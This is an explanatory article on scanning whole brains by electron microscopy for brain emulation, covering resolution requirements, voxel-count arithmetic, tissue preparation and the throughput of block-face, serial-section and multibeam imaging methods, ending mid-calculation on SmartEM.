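# Scanning whole brains by electron microscopy for brain emulation

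## What a brain scan must record, and how large the job is

Whole brain emulation means building a software model that reproduces a particular brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causal workings. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, give as reasons for wanting one a better understanding of the brain, the economic value of copyable minds and the prospect of back-up copies of individual people; Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, add the testing of neurological and psychiatric treatments. The first step is a scan of the brain's structure, and it destroys the brain: a laboratory fixes the tissue chemically, cuts it or mills it away in layers tens of nanometres thick, and takes a picture of every layer. (A nanometre, nm, is a millionth of a millimetre.)

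The scan should yield a connectome, a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Only electron microscopy has so far produced a connectome of a complete brain (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2025, *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*), and only for the tiny brains of worms and fruit flies. One of these maps, Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome*, covers every neuron in the brain and nerve cord of a single male fly. Mouse and human brains have not yet been mapped this way, mostly because they are so much larger.

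### Neurons, synapses and the limit of light microscopes

A neuron has a cell body and two sets of branches. The dendrites usually receive signals from other cells, and the axon usually sends signals on. Axons and dendrites meet at synapses. At a chemical synapse, the most common kind, a narrow gap called the cleft separates the two cells. *Automated Detection of Synapses in Serial Section Transmission Electron Microscopy Image Stacks* gives its width as 10–20 nm. Vesicles, which are spheres 40–50 nm across filled with a chemical messenger, cluster on the axon's side and release their contents into the cleft. The membranes on either side of the cleft are visibly thickened. Many dendrites also have spines, which are small knobs on thin necks. An excitatory synapse (one that makes the receiving cell more likely to fire) is typically on the head of a spine.

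Axons and dendrites fill almost all the space between cell bodies, forming a tangle called the neuropil. A single cubic millimetre holds thousands of metres of them, according to *Challenges of microtome‐based serial block‐face scanning electron microscopy in neuroscience*. The scan must make it possible to trace each one back to its cell and find every synapse along the way. *Advanced Technologies for Local Neural Circuits in the Cerebral Cortex* calls nearness an unreliable sign of a connection, since plenty of axons pass a dendrite without connecting to it. Biologists working with light microscopes used to assume a connection wherever an axon's swelling overlapped a dendritic spine, but confirming one requires seeing the thickened membranes that face each other. Sandberg and Bostrom note that synapses with a prominent thickening on the receiving side are mainly excitatory and those with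 a thin one appear to be inhibitory, though there are exceptions.

The thinnest axons and the necks of dendritic spines are about 50 nm wide. An ordinary light microscope can separate two points only if they are 200–300 nm apart sideways or around 1,000 nm apart along the line of sight, as Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*. A blur 250 nm wide covers five of the thinnest axons side by side. Anatomists have been able to trace neurons under light microscopes since the days of Cajal, more than a century ago, because their stains coloured only a few cells and left the rest invisible. When every cell is stained, neighbouring fibres merge into one another. In *Serial Block-Face Scanning Electron Microscopy to Reconstruct Three-Dimensional Tissue Nanostructure*, Denk and Horstmann (2004) gave this as the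 reason why reconstructing a complete circuit required an electron microscope.

Tavakoli and colleagues got round the limit by embedding brain tissue in a gel, swelling it about sixteenfold in each direction and photographing it with a standard light microscope. The effective resolution was about 20 nm sideways and 50 nm in depth, and they could trace axons and spines in the images. But their largest sample was about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and nobody has yet mapped a complete brain this way.

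### Two kinds of electron microscope

Electron microscopes use a beam of electrons instead of light, and magnetic lenses instead of glass ones. Electrons have a much shorter wavelength than visible light, so diffraction is no longer the main limit on resolution. Brain tissue has little contrast on its own, so laboratories first stain it with osmium and other heavy metals, which make the cell membranes stand out.

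In transmission electron microscopy (TEM), a beam passes through a section of tissue, typically 30–100 nm thick, and hits a detector underneath. Densely stained areas let fewer electrons through and appear darker. A camera captures the whole field of view at once. Scanning electron microscopy (SEM) images a surface. The microscope sweeps a finely focused beam across the sample row by row while a detector measures how many electrons scatter back from each spot, so an ordinary SEM builds its image one pixel at a time. But the sample need not be transparent to electrons, so it can be a section lying on tape or the top of a solid block.

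Both SEM and TEM can resolve fine detail in the plane of the image. Sandberg and Bostrom give resolutions of 1–20 nm for SEM and less than 1 nm for TEM. Depth is harder to resolve because both produce flat images, and the third dimension comes from stacking images of successive layers. A voxel is the smallest box of tissue that the scan records as one value. Its width and height are the size of a pixel and its depth is the thickness of a layer, so it is usually deeper than it is wide.

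An axon that runs straight down through the stack for one millimetre crosses 20,000 layers, each 50 nm thick, and a mistake at any of them can attach it to the wrong cell. Some human axons run much farther, from the motor cortex to the lower part of the spine.

### The 2008 specification

How fine the scan must be depends on how much of the brain's machinery the emulation has to copy. Nobody knew the answer in 2008, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question as unresolved. Sandberg and Bostrom took their working assumption from a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007, with invited experts in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology. Their report, usually called the roadmap, developed from a paper circulated among the participants.

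One participant, John Fiala, introduced a scale of detail, which the roadmap adapts into eleven levels. Level 1 includes only high-level information processing, while level 11 includes quantum interactions within and between molecules. An informal poll of the attendees pointed to levels 4 to 6. A level 4 model contains every neuron's connections, its firing properties and the changing state of its synapses. Level 5 adds the electrical state of the cell membrane, including its ion channels, the pores through which charged atoms pass. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites in each compartment of the cell. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, while two others suspected that the first emulations would need some elements from levels 8 and 9, which describe the states of protein complexes and their positions in the cell.

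The voxel must be small enough to trace the thinnest parts of neurons. Spine necks and the thinnest axons are about 50 nm across or less, and tracing them among similar structures takes several pixels across their width. Sandberg and Bostrom set the requirement at about 5 nm in at least two directions, which puts ten pixels across a 50 nm axon. For depth, the workshop chose 50 nm, then a typical section thickness in tracing studies. This gave a voxel of 5 × 5 × 50 nm, or 1,250 cubic nanometres. Resolution is coarsest in depth, so a 50 nm axon lying flat in the plane of the cut appears in only one or two layers, and whoever traces it depends on the fine pixels within those layers.

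This requirement is fairly tentative. It is based on the size of the smallest structure that has to be traced and on an informal vote about the level of detail needed, and nobody could have tested it because there was no working emulation.

The microscopes of 2008 already seemed to meet this standard. All but one of the electron-microscope techniques in the roadmap's comparison had shown enough resolution to map connections exactly, and even to count the vesicles in a single synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if emulation needs level 5 or something coarser, resolution was apparently solved, and what remained was to manage the tissue and data and scale the methods up to large brains. If emulation needs finer levels, sharper images would help little, because the missing information is chemical. The poll's range extended to level 6, which is finer than the levels for which they considered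 resolution solved.

Even modest samples would have taken far too long to scan. The roadmap gives the example of 10 mm³ of tissue, roughly the amount needed to study how a few cells in the visual cortex come to respond to lines at a particular angle. At the specified resolution, that is 8 × 10¹⁵ voxels. Microscopes that imaged the face of a solid block recorded about 100,000 voxels per second at the time, so the scan would have taken on the order of 2,000 years.

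### The arithmetic of a whole brain

The same calculation works for any brain and any microscope:

**time = tissue volume ÷ (voxel volume × effective rate per machine × number of machines)**

The effective rate is the average number of voxels that one machine records per second over the whole campaign, including pauses while the stage moves, an operator changes the sample or the machine is repaired. It is always lower than the burst rate, which is the speed while the beam is on. On the fastest instruments, the burst rate is more than ten times the effective rate. Using the burst rate in the formula gives a finish date too early for any laboratory to meet. The formula assumes that machines can share the work, which they can once the tissue is in pieces. It leaves out the time needed to cut the brain and to turn the images into a wiring diagram.

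A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 mm³, or 5 × 10²⁰ cubic nanometres. At 1,250 cubic nanometres per voxel, a scan of the whole brain would contain 4 × 10¹⁷ voxels. One machine with an effective rate of one million voxels per second would need 4 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 12,700 years, to record them. At one billion voxels per second it would need about 13 years, and thirteen such machines could finish in about one year.

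The table shows the same calculation for three brains, with volumes from Collins and colleagues and rounded neuron counts from Zanichelli and colleagues. The times are for a single machine.

| Brain | Volume (mm³) | Neurons | Voxels of 5 × 5 × 50 nm | Time at 1 million voxels per second | Time at 1 billion voxels per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 0.0175 | 140,000 | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 162 days | 4 hours |
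| Mouse | 500 | 70 million | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 12,700 years | 13 years |
| Human | 1,200,000 | 86 billion | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 30 million years | 30,000 years |

The human count is nearly twice the number of square millimetres on the surface of the Earth.

Estimates of brain volume vary by source. Zanichelli and colleagues put the mouse brain at 420–460 mm³ and the human brain at 1.0–1.4 million mm³, close to the figures in the table. But their figure for the fly brain, about 0.04 mm³ including the optic lobes behind the eyes, is more than double the table's. This matters when people use the fly brain to judge how much further scanning has to go, because a mouse brain equals about 29,000 fly brains by the table's figures and about 11,000 by theirs.

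Sandberg and Bostrom give two voxel counts for a human brain, 1.1 × 10²¹ in one passage and 1.4 × 10²¹ in another. At 1,250 cubic nanometres per voxel, these correspond to brain volumes of about 1.4 and 1.75 litres. The smaller volume is at the upper end of the normal range and the larger looks too high, but the voxel count is on the order of 10²¹ either way.

Voxel size matters more than any of this. Collins and colleagues assume that software and human tracers could still follow neurons with voxels just under 13 × 13 × 46 nm, or under 18 nm in every direction. At 13 × 13 × 46 nm, the machine recording a billion voxels per second would finish a mouse brain in two years instead of 13. Zanichelli and colleagues report a customary range of voxel sizes, and at the fine end of it, with 10 nm cubes, a mouse brain would take 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels. That is only a quarter more than the roadmap's specification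 requires, and the depth resolution is five times better.

Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the larger voxels are a best case, because tracing an axon also depends on noise, contrast and how even the stain is. The three high-throughput electron-microscope systems they compare all used voxels smaller than the roadmap's, between 528 and 640 cubic nanometres. At the finest of these settings, 4 × 4 × 33 nm, the same machine would take 30 years to scan the mouse brain.

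## Preparing, cutting and imaging the tissue

Fresh brain tissue decays and is too soft to cut into layers a few dozen nanometres thick. Before the scan, a laboratory has to fix it chemically, stain it with heavy metals and embed it in hard resin.

### Fixing, staining and embedding

With a mouse, the laboratory usually pumps the fixative through the blood vessels of the anaesthetised animal, because the capillaries carry it to every part of the brain. The fixative is a mixture of paraformaldehyde and glutaraldehyde, which tie proteins together and hold the cells in shape. In the recipe given in *Connectomic reconstruction from hippocampal CA3 reveals spatially graded mossy fiber inputs*, the brain then spends another 36 hours in the same mixture before a vibrating blade cuts it into slices 300 µm thick. (A micrometre, µm, is a thousandth of a millimetre.)

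Staining takes about two days. Pieces of the slices soak for three hours in osmium tetroxide, which binds to membranes, and then for 50 minutes in thiocarbohydrazide, which sticks to the osmium and lets more of it attach. After three more hours in osmium, they soak overnight in uranyl acetate and then for two hours in a lead solution. The metals make the membranes visible. They also help to prevent charging, a build-up of electrons in the sample that spoils the image, as *Double staining method for array tomography using scanning electron microscopy* explains.

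Epoxy resin does not mix with water, so the laboratory first replaces the water in the tissue with acetone or alcohol, in steps of increasing concentration. It then replaces the solvent with liquid resin and hardens the resin. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a diamond knife cuts smoothly only if the resin has soaked in evenly and is equally hard throughout the block.

All of this is much easier with a thin slice than with a whole brain. No point in a 300 µm slice is more than 150 µm from a surface. The time a chemical needs to soak into tissue grows roughly with the square of the depth. If a mouse brain were a ball of 500 mm³, its centre would be 4.9 mm deep, about 33 times deeper than the middle of the slice, and a three-hour osmium bath would have to last more than four months. This is a crude estimate, since osmium reacts with the tissue as it soaks in and chemists can change the recipe.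 But if the stain does not reach the centre, the membranes there stay pale and nobody can trace the axons passing through. Slicing the brain before staining would avoid the problem, but it would sever every axon that crosses a cut while the tissue is still soft and easily deformed.

Mikula and Denk (2015), in *High-resolution whole-brain staining for electron microscopic circuit reconstruction*, stained whole mouse brains. They used pyrogallol instead of thiocarbohydrazide to build up the osmium, and in the parts they imaged, people could follow axons and recognise synapses. They did not cut and image a complete brain, so it was still unknown whether such a block would section cleanly from end to end.

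### Shaving the block inside the microscope

Serial block-face SEM (SBFSEM) puts a microtome, a machine for cutting very thin slices, inside the vacuum chamber of a scanning electron microscope. The microscope images the top of the block, a diamond knife shaves off a layer, which is discarded, and the microscope images the fresh surface. Denk and Horstmann's 2004 version cut layers of 50–70 nm, and the block shifted sideways by less than 10 nm between images. Knives have improved since, but *Enhanced FIB-SEM systems for large-volume 3D imaging* (Xu, Hayworth and colleagues, 2017) reports that diamond-knife cutting becomes inconsistent when the layers are thinner than about 20 nm.

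The main problem is damage from the electron beam. A clear image requires many electrons per pixel, and they damage the top of the block, which the knife has to cut next. Sandberg and Bostrom call this damage "cooking". A weaker beam does less damage but gives a noisier image.

Scanning time limits the size of the block. Denk and Horstmann estimated that a cube 200 µm on a side would take about a day to scan at a resolution of 20 nm and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10. With voxels of 10 × 10 × 50 nm and a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, the same cube would take about a year. In 2008 the largest volumes cut by block-face methods were under 0.01 mm³.

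Focused ion beam SEM (FIBSEM) follows the same cycle but removes each layer with a beam of gallium ions. There is no knife, so damage to the surface matters much less. The early machines described in the roadmap removed 30–50 nm at a time from a block face of about 100 × 100 µm. Later ones remove only a few nanometres at a time, so they can record voxels 8 nm on each side.

The extra depth resolution seems to help a lot. Xu and colleagues describe a comparison between FIBSEM images of part of the fly's visual system, with 10 nm cubic voxels, and earlier TEM images of the same region, made from 40 nm sections. In a single column of cells, the FIBSEM images revealed 50% more synaptic connections and were turned into a wiring diagram three to five times faster. The tissue came from different specimens, so some of the difference may have other causes, but a thin branch lying flat within a 40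 nm section is easy to miss.

In FIBSEM, if the block measures more than 60–100 µm in the direction of the ion beam, the beam starts to remove material unevenly and leaves streaks and waves on the surface. Interruptions can also cause tissue to be lost, because a machine that restarts in slightly the wrong position can mill away tissue it has not imaged. Some are unavoidable, since the ion source needs attention every four to six days.

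Xu and colleagues rebuilt the machine so that it would pause as soon as something went wrong and resume at the same place. They tested it by imaging a 180 × 100 × 50 µm block of fly brain, which took 100 days. The run had more than 20 planned stops and several breakdowns, including a complete pump failure, and left one noticeable flaw in the images. At 8 nm per voxel, that is an effective rate of about 200,000 voxels per second. Making FIBSEM run continuously for long periods took nearly a decade, according to Virtual Fly Brain's *The history of fruit fly connectomics at Janelia* (2026).

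### Collecting the sections

The older approach is to cut the whole block before imaging any of it. In serial-section TEM, a diamond knife cuts a section about 40–50 nm thick, which floats onto a small trough of water. In the traditional procedure, a technician picks the section up with an eyelash and lays it across the slot in a small metal grid, so that electrons can pass through. Microscopes in 2008 could not accept sections wider than 1–2 mm.

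Any section can be lost, torn, folded or scratched, and sections stretch by different amounts. Software has to correct the distortions before anyone can trace an axon from one image to the next. Losing one 50 nm section leaves a gap as deep as the thinnest axons are wide. If several consecutive sections are missing, it can be impossible to match the axons on one side of the gap to those on the other.

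ATLUM, a prototype built at Harvard, automated the collection of brain sections. It works like a lathe. A strip of embedded tissue 1–2 mm wide, 10 mm long and 0.5 mm deep sits on a steel axle, and a diamond knife peels off one section with every turn. Sensors hold the knife's position to within about 10 nm, which allows sections thinner than 40 nm. Each section slides onto water and then onto a moving plastic tape, and its front edge attaches to the tape before the knife has finished cutting the back edge. The tape then goes to an SEM, so the sections don't need a fragile grid.

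ATLUM's largest run by 2008 was 400 sections, each 45 nm thick and 6.3 mm² in area, or about 0.1 mm³ of tissue. It cut a section every four minutes. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that at this speed the machine would need about three months to cut 10 mm³, so one machine would need roughly 12 years for a mouse brain. ATLUM's successor, ATUM, replaces the lathe with an ordinary ultramicrotome, in which the block moves up and down past a fixed knife. Tape still catches the sections, and the laboratory later cuts it into strips and mounts them on silicon wafers for the SEM. Tape makes losing a section less likely, but sections can still crack or wrinkle.

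Ordinary tape would block the beam of a TEM. Sandberg and Bostrom had ruled out TEM for volumes as large as 10 mm³ because people still collected the sections by hand, but they suggested that a machine like ATLUM might one day use slotted tape. GridTape has a row of slots, each covered by a film thin enough for electrons to pass through, and the collecting machine lays one section over each slot. Collecting sections automatically in this way removed the main objection to TEM. Gillet and colleagues (2026) list grid-tape microscopy, SBFSEM and FIBSEM among the methods that have made large scans of nervous systems possible.

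### Destroying each layer or keeping it

With a block-face method, the tissue stays in one piece until it is imaged, so successive images need little alignment and no section can be lost. But each cut destroys the layer just imaged, so the microscope cannot go back to it. Because nobody knows in advance where the thin axons run, the microscope has to image everything at full resolution the first time.

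An operator can image collected sections more than once, whether to retake a blurred image or to look at one region more closely years later. The sections can also take more stain after cutting, while a solid block has to take it all beforehand. In 2008 the extra stain let an SEM record about a million voxels per second from ATLUM sections, ten times as many as block-face microscopes recorded from their lightly stained blocks. Sandberg and Bostrom add that a laboratory could treat the same sections with other stains to map particular chemicals, which could matter a great deal if an emulation needs more than the wiring.

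In their exercise with 10 mm³ of visual cortex, imaging every ATLUM section in full would take about 200 years, compared with 2,000 for block-face imaging. But the aim was to trace only a hundred or so neurons, so a researcher could image the whole library of sections coarsely in a few days, find a suitable cell and then take fine images only where its branches went. If that required a thousandth of the volume, the fine imaging would take a few months.

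The saving is much smaller for whole brain emulation, which needs all the neurons. For a complete human brain, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that a tenth of it would need the finest imaging, with coarser images for the insides of cell bodies and the long nerve fibers of white matter. This cuts the job to a tenth of the time rather than a thousandth. The better reason for keeping the sections of a whole brain may be that they can be imaged again, since a scan that takes years is bound to include some bad images.

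### Two routes to a complete fly brain

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that ATLUM had the best prospects for large volumes, and they considered TEM and FIBSEM impractical for 10 mm³. Researchers later used TEM and FIBSEM to image complete fly brains. These results do not contradict Sandberg and Bostrom, because a fly's brain is smaller than 0.1 mm³.

The TEM route came first. Janelia's *Complete Fly Brain Imaged at Nanoscale Resolution* (2018) announced images of the whole brain of an adult female fly. The team cut the brain into 7,062 sections about 40 nm thick and collected them on individual grids, which is practical for a brain this small. They then used two fast microscopes to take 21 million pictures, about 3,000 per section, with pixels about 4 nm wide. In FlyWire, an online project, scientists and trained proofreaders later corrected the output of tracing software to turn the images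 into a map of 139,255 neurons, published in October 2024.

FIBSEM's ion beam mills evenly across at most 100 µm, but a fly's brain is about 250 µm across even without the optic lobes on either side. Janelia therefore used a hot knife, a heated and oiled diamond knife, to cut the embedded brain into slabs 20 µm thick. Each slab goes into its own FIBSEM, so several machines can image one brain at the same time, and software then flattens the image stacks and joins them. This is a compromise between the two approaches, with a few dozen cuts to match up instead of several thousand.

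Scheffer, Xu and colleagues (2020) mapped about half of the central brain of a female fly in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*. They cut the brain into 37 slabs and imaged 13 of them on two machines, recording 26 trillion voxels. Each cut destroyed about 30 nm of tissue, or 0.15% of a slab's thickness. The finest branches of fly neurons are usually about 50 nm wide, so most could still be matched across the gap, although a few are as thin as 15 nm.

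A bad slab would have wasted months of machine time. The team therefore examined each one with X-rays before putting it in the microscope.

Staining turned out to be as important as the machines. Tissue with more metal in it scatters more electrons back to the detector, so the beam can spend less time on each pixel. But heavily stained blocks cut badly. *En bloc preparation of Drosophila brains enables high-throughput FIB-SEM connectomics* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a decade of attempts to make heavily stained blocks that cut well. Fast freezing under high pressure preserved the cells well but left cracks in larger pieces. The team had more success fixing the brain chemically and lowering the temperature to −25 °C while they replaced the water, which reduces swelling and shrinkage.

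The table compares three versions of this method, all imaged at 8 nm. The last column is the daily volume divided by the volume of a voxel and by the number of seconds in a day.

| Staining | Burst rate (voxels per second) | Volume per machine per day (µm³) | Hot-knife cutting | Average over the day (voxels per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.25 million | 20,000 | Yes, 20 µm slabs | 0.45 million |
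| With added heavy metals | 2.5 million | 40,000 | Yes, 25 µm slabs, after coating the brain in protein | 0.9 million |
| Strongest | 10 million | 150,000 | No | 3.4 million |

Imaging was almost four times as fast with the strongest stain as with the middle version, but Lu and colleagues could use the strongest only on pieces small enough not to need the hot knife, such as the nervous system of a newly hatched larva. They used the middle version for the whole nervous system of an adult. The roadmap's figure of 100,000 voxels per second for block-face imaging rested on the assumption that a solid block can take only a light stain, but these results show that it can take a much heavier one.

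The largest FIBSEM scan of a fly covers the brain and nerve cord of a male. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, report that seven machines took 13 months to record 160 trillion voxels, each an 8 nm cube. The total volume, 0.082 mm³, is larger than that of the fly brains in the earlier arithmetic, partly because it includes the nerve cord. *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, from the British public research funder UKRI, gives the number of tissue pieces as 66. Lu and colleagues had described an adult nervous system as parts of 53 slabs, 27 from the brain and 26 from the nerve cord, so the two counts either include different pieces or refer to different specimens.

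The effective rate follows from these figures. Thirteen months is about 34 million seconds, so seven machines had 239 million machine-seconds between them:

**160 trillion voxels ÷ 239 million machine-seconds ≈ 0.67 million voxels per second per machine**

That is about a quarter of the burst rate in the table for this kind of staining, and three quarters of the average over a working day. It is lower than the burst rate partly because of the time the ion beam spends milling, and a scan lasting more than a year also loses time to repairs and changes of sample. The scan used a total of 7.6 machine-years. Xu and colleagues had predicted in 2017 that a fly's brain without the nerve cord would take about five, so their forecast was reasonable.

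The final paper appeared in *Cell* in September 2026, with nearly the same neuron count as the preprint. The preprint has 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. The published version has 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an account by MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that helped to lead the project. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) gives 125 million connections, while the preprint reports 312 million receiving sites found by software. The figures are compatible because only 40.1% of the detected connections have proofread neurons on both sides, and 40.1% of 312 million is 125 million.

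Janelia has also imaged the nervous system of a female fly by FIBSEM, as its *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) reports. These machines are still far too slow for anything much larger than a fly. At the rate achieved on the male, imaging the roadmap's 10 mm³ of visual cortex would take about 920 machine-years. That is less than half the 2,000 years estimated in 2008, even though the voxels are less than half the size.

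## Making the imaging faster

Sandberg and Bostrom expected technology developed for making computer chips to speed up imaging. Chipmakers wanted to draw circuit patterns with electron beams, which can produce finer features than ultraviolet light. One beam was too slow for mass production, so several companies and research groups were developing machines with hundreds or thousands of beams. Such a machine is essentially an SEM, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought it would be straightforward to make one take pictures. They forecast that within ten years, by about 2018, an SEM could have 1,000 beams, each recording a million voxels per second.

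### The 1,000-beam forecast

They then calculated, "very tentatively", how long 1,000 of these microscopes would take to image a human brain. They started from 1.1 × 10²¹ voxels and assumed that only a tenth would need full resolution:

**1.1 × 10²⁰ voxels ÷ (1,000 microscopes × 1,000 beams × 10⁶ voxels per second) = 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.5 years**

If all of the tissue needed full resolution, the same microscopes would take 35 years to image it. The calculation also assumes that the beams never pause, so the effective rate equals the burst rate.

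Microscopes reached the forecast speed early and with far fewer beams. *High-resolution, high-throughput imaging with a multibeam scanning electron microscope* (Eberle, Mikula and colleagues, 2015) described a 61-beam machine from the German company Carl Zeiss. Each beam could record about 20 million pixels per second, or 1.22 billion in total, although the team ran the machine at 0.45 billion on mouse brain tissue. A later model with 91 beams has a burst rate of up to 1.8 billion pixels per second on brain tissue, according to *Fast imaging of millimeter-scale areas with beam deflection transmission electron microscopy* (Zheng, Own and colleagues, 2024).

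Dividing the current among many beams, each with its own detector, avoids two limits on the speed of a single beam. To scan faster, a single beam must spend less time on each pixel, so it needs more current to deliver enough electrons for a clear image. But electrons repel one another, so a strong beam spreads out and blurs the image. The detector's maximum speed also limits how fast a single beam can scan.

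The microscope then has to keep the signals from the different beams apart. In the Zeiss machine, the beams land on the sample in a hexagonal pattern, 12 µm apart, and each scans its own small tile. They knock low-energy electrons, called secondary electrons, out of the surface. A magnetic field steers these away from the incoming beams, and lenses project them as 61 separate spots, each onto its own detector. Less than 1% of the signal leaks between neighbouring beams. Software joins the tiles into a picture about 100 µm wide, and the stage moves the sample to the next position.

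### Why the effective rate is lower

Zheng and colleagues cite an effective rate of 0.19 billion pixels per second for a large dataset from a 61-beam SEM. That is about a tenth of the 91-beam machine's 1.8 billion, partly because the 61-beam machine has fewer beams and spent 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) on each pixel instead of 50. Even without pauses, it could record only 0.305 billion pixels per second at that setting, so pauses reduced its speed by a little over a third.

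How fast a beam can sweep depends on the tissue and its stain. *SmartEM* (Meirovitch, Chandok and colleagues, 2025) reports that an expert operator chose 800 nanoseconds per pixel for one multibeam scan of mouse cortex. At that setting, even 91 beams record only 0.11 billion pixels per second.

Pauses also matter more as the number of beams grows (Eberle and Zeidler, 2018, *Multi-Beam Scanning Electron Microscopy for High-Throughput Imaging in Connectomics Research*). At 0.45 billion pixels per second, the 61-beam machine records a field of 500 million pixels in 1.1 seconds. One beam sweeping at the same speed would take 68 seconds. A one-second stage movement would add 1.5% to the single-beam scan time and 90% to the multibeam scan time.

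### Two cubic millimetres of cortex

In 2016, *Progress Towards Mammalian Whole-Brain Cellular Connectomics* estimated that imaging a whole mammalian brain would require a speed of more than a billion pixels per second, including time for stage movements. Two actual scans of about a cubic millimetre each fell short of that speed.

H01 is a sample of human temporal cortex that surgeons removed from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. In *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues collected 5,019 ATUM sections, averaging 33.9 nm thick, and imaged them on a 61-beam SEM with 4 nm pixels. The sample spans the full 3 mm depth of the cortex but is only 0.17 mm thick, because imaging more sections would have taken too long.

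Collins and colleagues report that imaging took 326 days. The dataset is 1.4 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), so at one byte per pixel the microscope averaged about 50 million pixels per second. At that rate, the roadmap's 1,000 microscopes would need about 70 years to image a human brain, even with only a tenth of the tissue imaged at full resolution.

The other scan comes from MICrONS, a project on the mouse visual cortex. Researchers first used a protein that glows when a cell is active to record the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse while it watched videos. They then fixed the brain and imaged the same piece of cortex by electron microscopy. The MICrONS Consortium published the recordings and the reconstructed wiring in *Nature* in April 2025.

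*A petascale automated imaging pipeline for mapping neuronal circuits* (Yin, Brittain and colleagues, 2020) describes the imaging, which took just under six months in 2018. The team bought second-hand transmission microscopes, a 1980s model, for about $125,000 each and modified them, spending about as much again on new parts. GridTape carried 26,500 sections through the microscopes, up to 5,500 on a reel, so the machines could run day and night without anyone changing the sample. Software checked each picture for focus and overlap as it came in. The team re-imaged about 10% of the material.

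With its newer camera, each microscope had a burst rate of 500 million pixels per second and a net rate of 100 million after stage movements and image checks. The average over the campaign was lower still. Two petabytes in six months comes to about 21 million pixels per second for each of six microscopes. The team had started with smaller cameras and replaced only three of them during the run, and it estimated that the microscopes were working 65% of the time. (Yin and colleagues give the number of microscopes as six in their summary and five in their account of the run. With five, the average would be about 25 million.)

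### Moving the beam instead of the stage

A TEM camera captures only a small patch of a section at a time. Even with the larger camera, imaging a square millimetre took about 2,600 pictures in the MICrONS scan. After each picture, moving the stage and letting the vibration die down took about 100 milliseconds, roughly as long as the exposure.

Beam-deflection TEM removes most of these waits. Magnetic coils above the section tilt the beam onto a neighbouring patch, and coils below it bend the image back onto the camera. The microscope takes nine pictures in a 3 × 3 grid before the stage has to move. Zheng and colleagues found that stage movement took only 4% of the time spent imaging a section, and waiting for the beam to settle took another 6%. The camera was exposing more than 30% of the time, compared with 15% on the earlier system. The eight outer pictures are slightly noisier than the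 central one, but the software could still join them and trace cells through them.

Four of these microscopes were installed at Princeton. Together, they are projected to image a cubic millimetre in 24 days if they run without interruption, or in 37 days at 65% uptime. At the time of the paper, one or two of the four were usually out of service for repairs or testing, and the software for long unattended runs still needed work.

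The 37-day projection also depends on using 3.6 nm pixels and a 40-millisecond exposure. It rises to 83 days with the 3 nm pixels and 120-millisecond exposure that Zheng and colleagues used for their first dataset. Their evidence for the shorter exposure is that traced cells looked similar in two small volumes, one of 55 sections at the long exposure and one of 20 at the short exposure. This is encouraging, but errors that occur once in a thousand sections would not show in a stack of 20.

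### What $100 million of microscopes could do

Collins and colleagues compared the three systems by asking what $100 million worth of each would achieve. For beam-deflection TEM they use 0.3 mm³ per microscope per month, which fits the projection for microscopes that almost never stop. At 65% uptime the arithmetic for a mouse brain is:

**500 mm³ × 37 days × 4 microscopes ÷ 200 microscopes = 370 days**

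The last row of the table adds this case to their figures.

| System | Rate per microscope (mm³ per month) | Basis of the rate | Cost per microscope | Microscopes for $100 million | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated TEM (MICrONS) | 0.028 | Measured | $250,000 | 400 | 3.75 years | 9,000 years |
| 61-beam SEM (H01) | 0.095 | Measured | $4 million | 25 | 17.5 years | 42,000 years |
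| Beam-deflection TEM, nearly full uptime | 0.3 | Projected | $500,000 | 200 | 0.69 years | 1,670 years |
| Beam-deflection TEM, 65% uptime | 0.2 | Projected | $500,000 | 200 | 1.0 year | 2,400 years |

The 61-beam SEM was more than three times as fast as one of the MICrONS microscopes, which were old TEMs with new cameras, but it cost sixteen times as much. For the same money, the TEMs imaged nearly five times as much tissue. The roadmap had predicted that TEM would fall behind SEM, partly because multibeam SEMs were coming.

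These prices leave out staff, buildings, cutting machines and computers. They are also for second-hand microscopes, and a buyer who wanted hundreds might have to buy new ones, though Collins and colleagues suggest that large orders could lower their price. Even so, at the rate already measured for the MICrONS microscopes, 400 of them could image a mouse brain within four years for $100 million, if they ran as steadily as six did. Imaging a human brain remains out of reach in every row of the table.

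### Recording fewer pixels

A thick dendrite with a dark membrane is easy to identify even in a noisy image, but a bundle of thin axons needs a slow scan. An ordinary SEM spends the same time on every pixel, usually about 1,000 nanoseconds for this kind of work.

SmartEM, from Harvard, MIT and their partners, gives the extra time only to the difficult parts. The microscope sweeps the whole area quickly. A neural network, which the team trained on fast and slow scans of the same tissue, marks the places where tracing software would probably split one cell or merge two, and the microscope scans those again slowly. In one test on mouse cortex, Meirovitch and colleagues used 75 nanoseconds per pixel for the first pass and 800 for the second, which covered 10% of the area:

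**75 + 0.1 × 800 = 155 nanoseconds per pixel**

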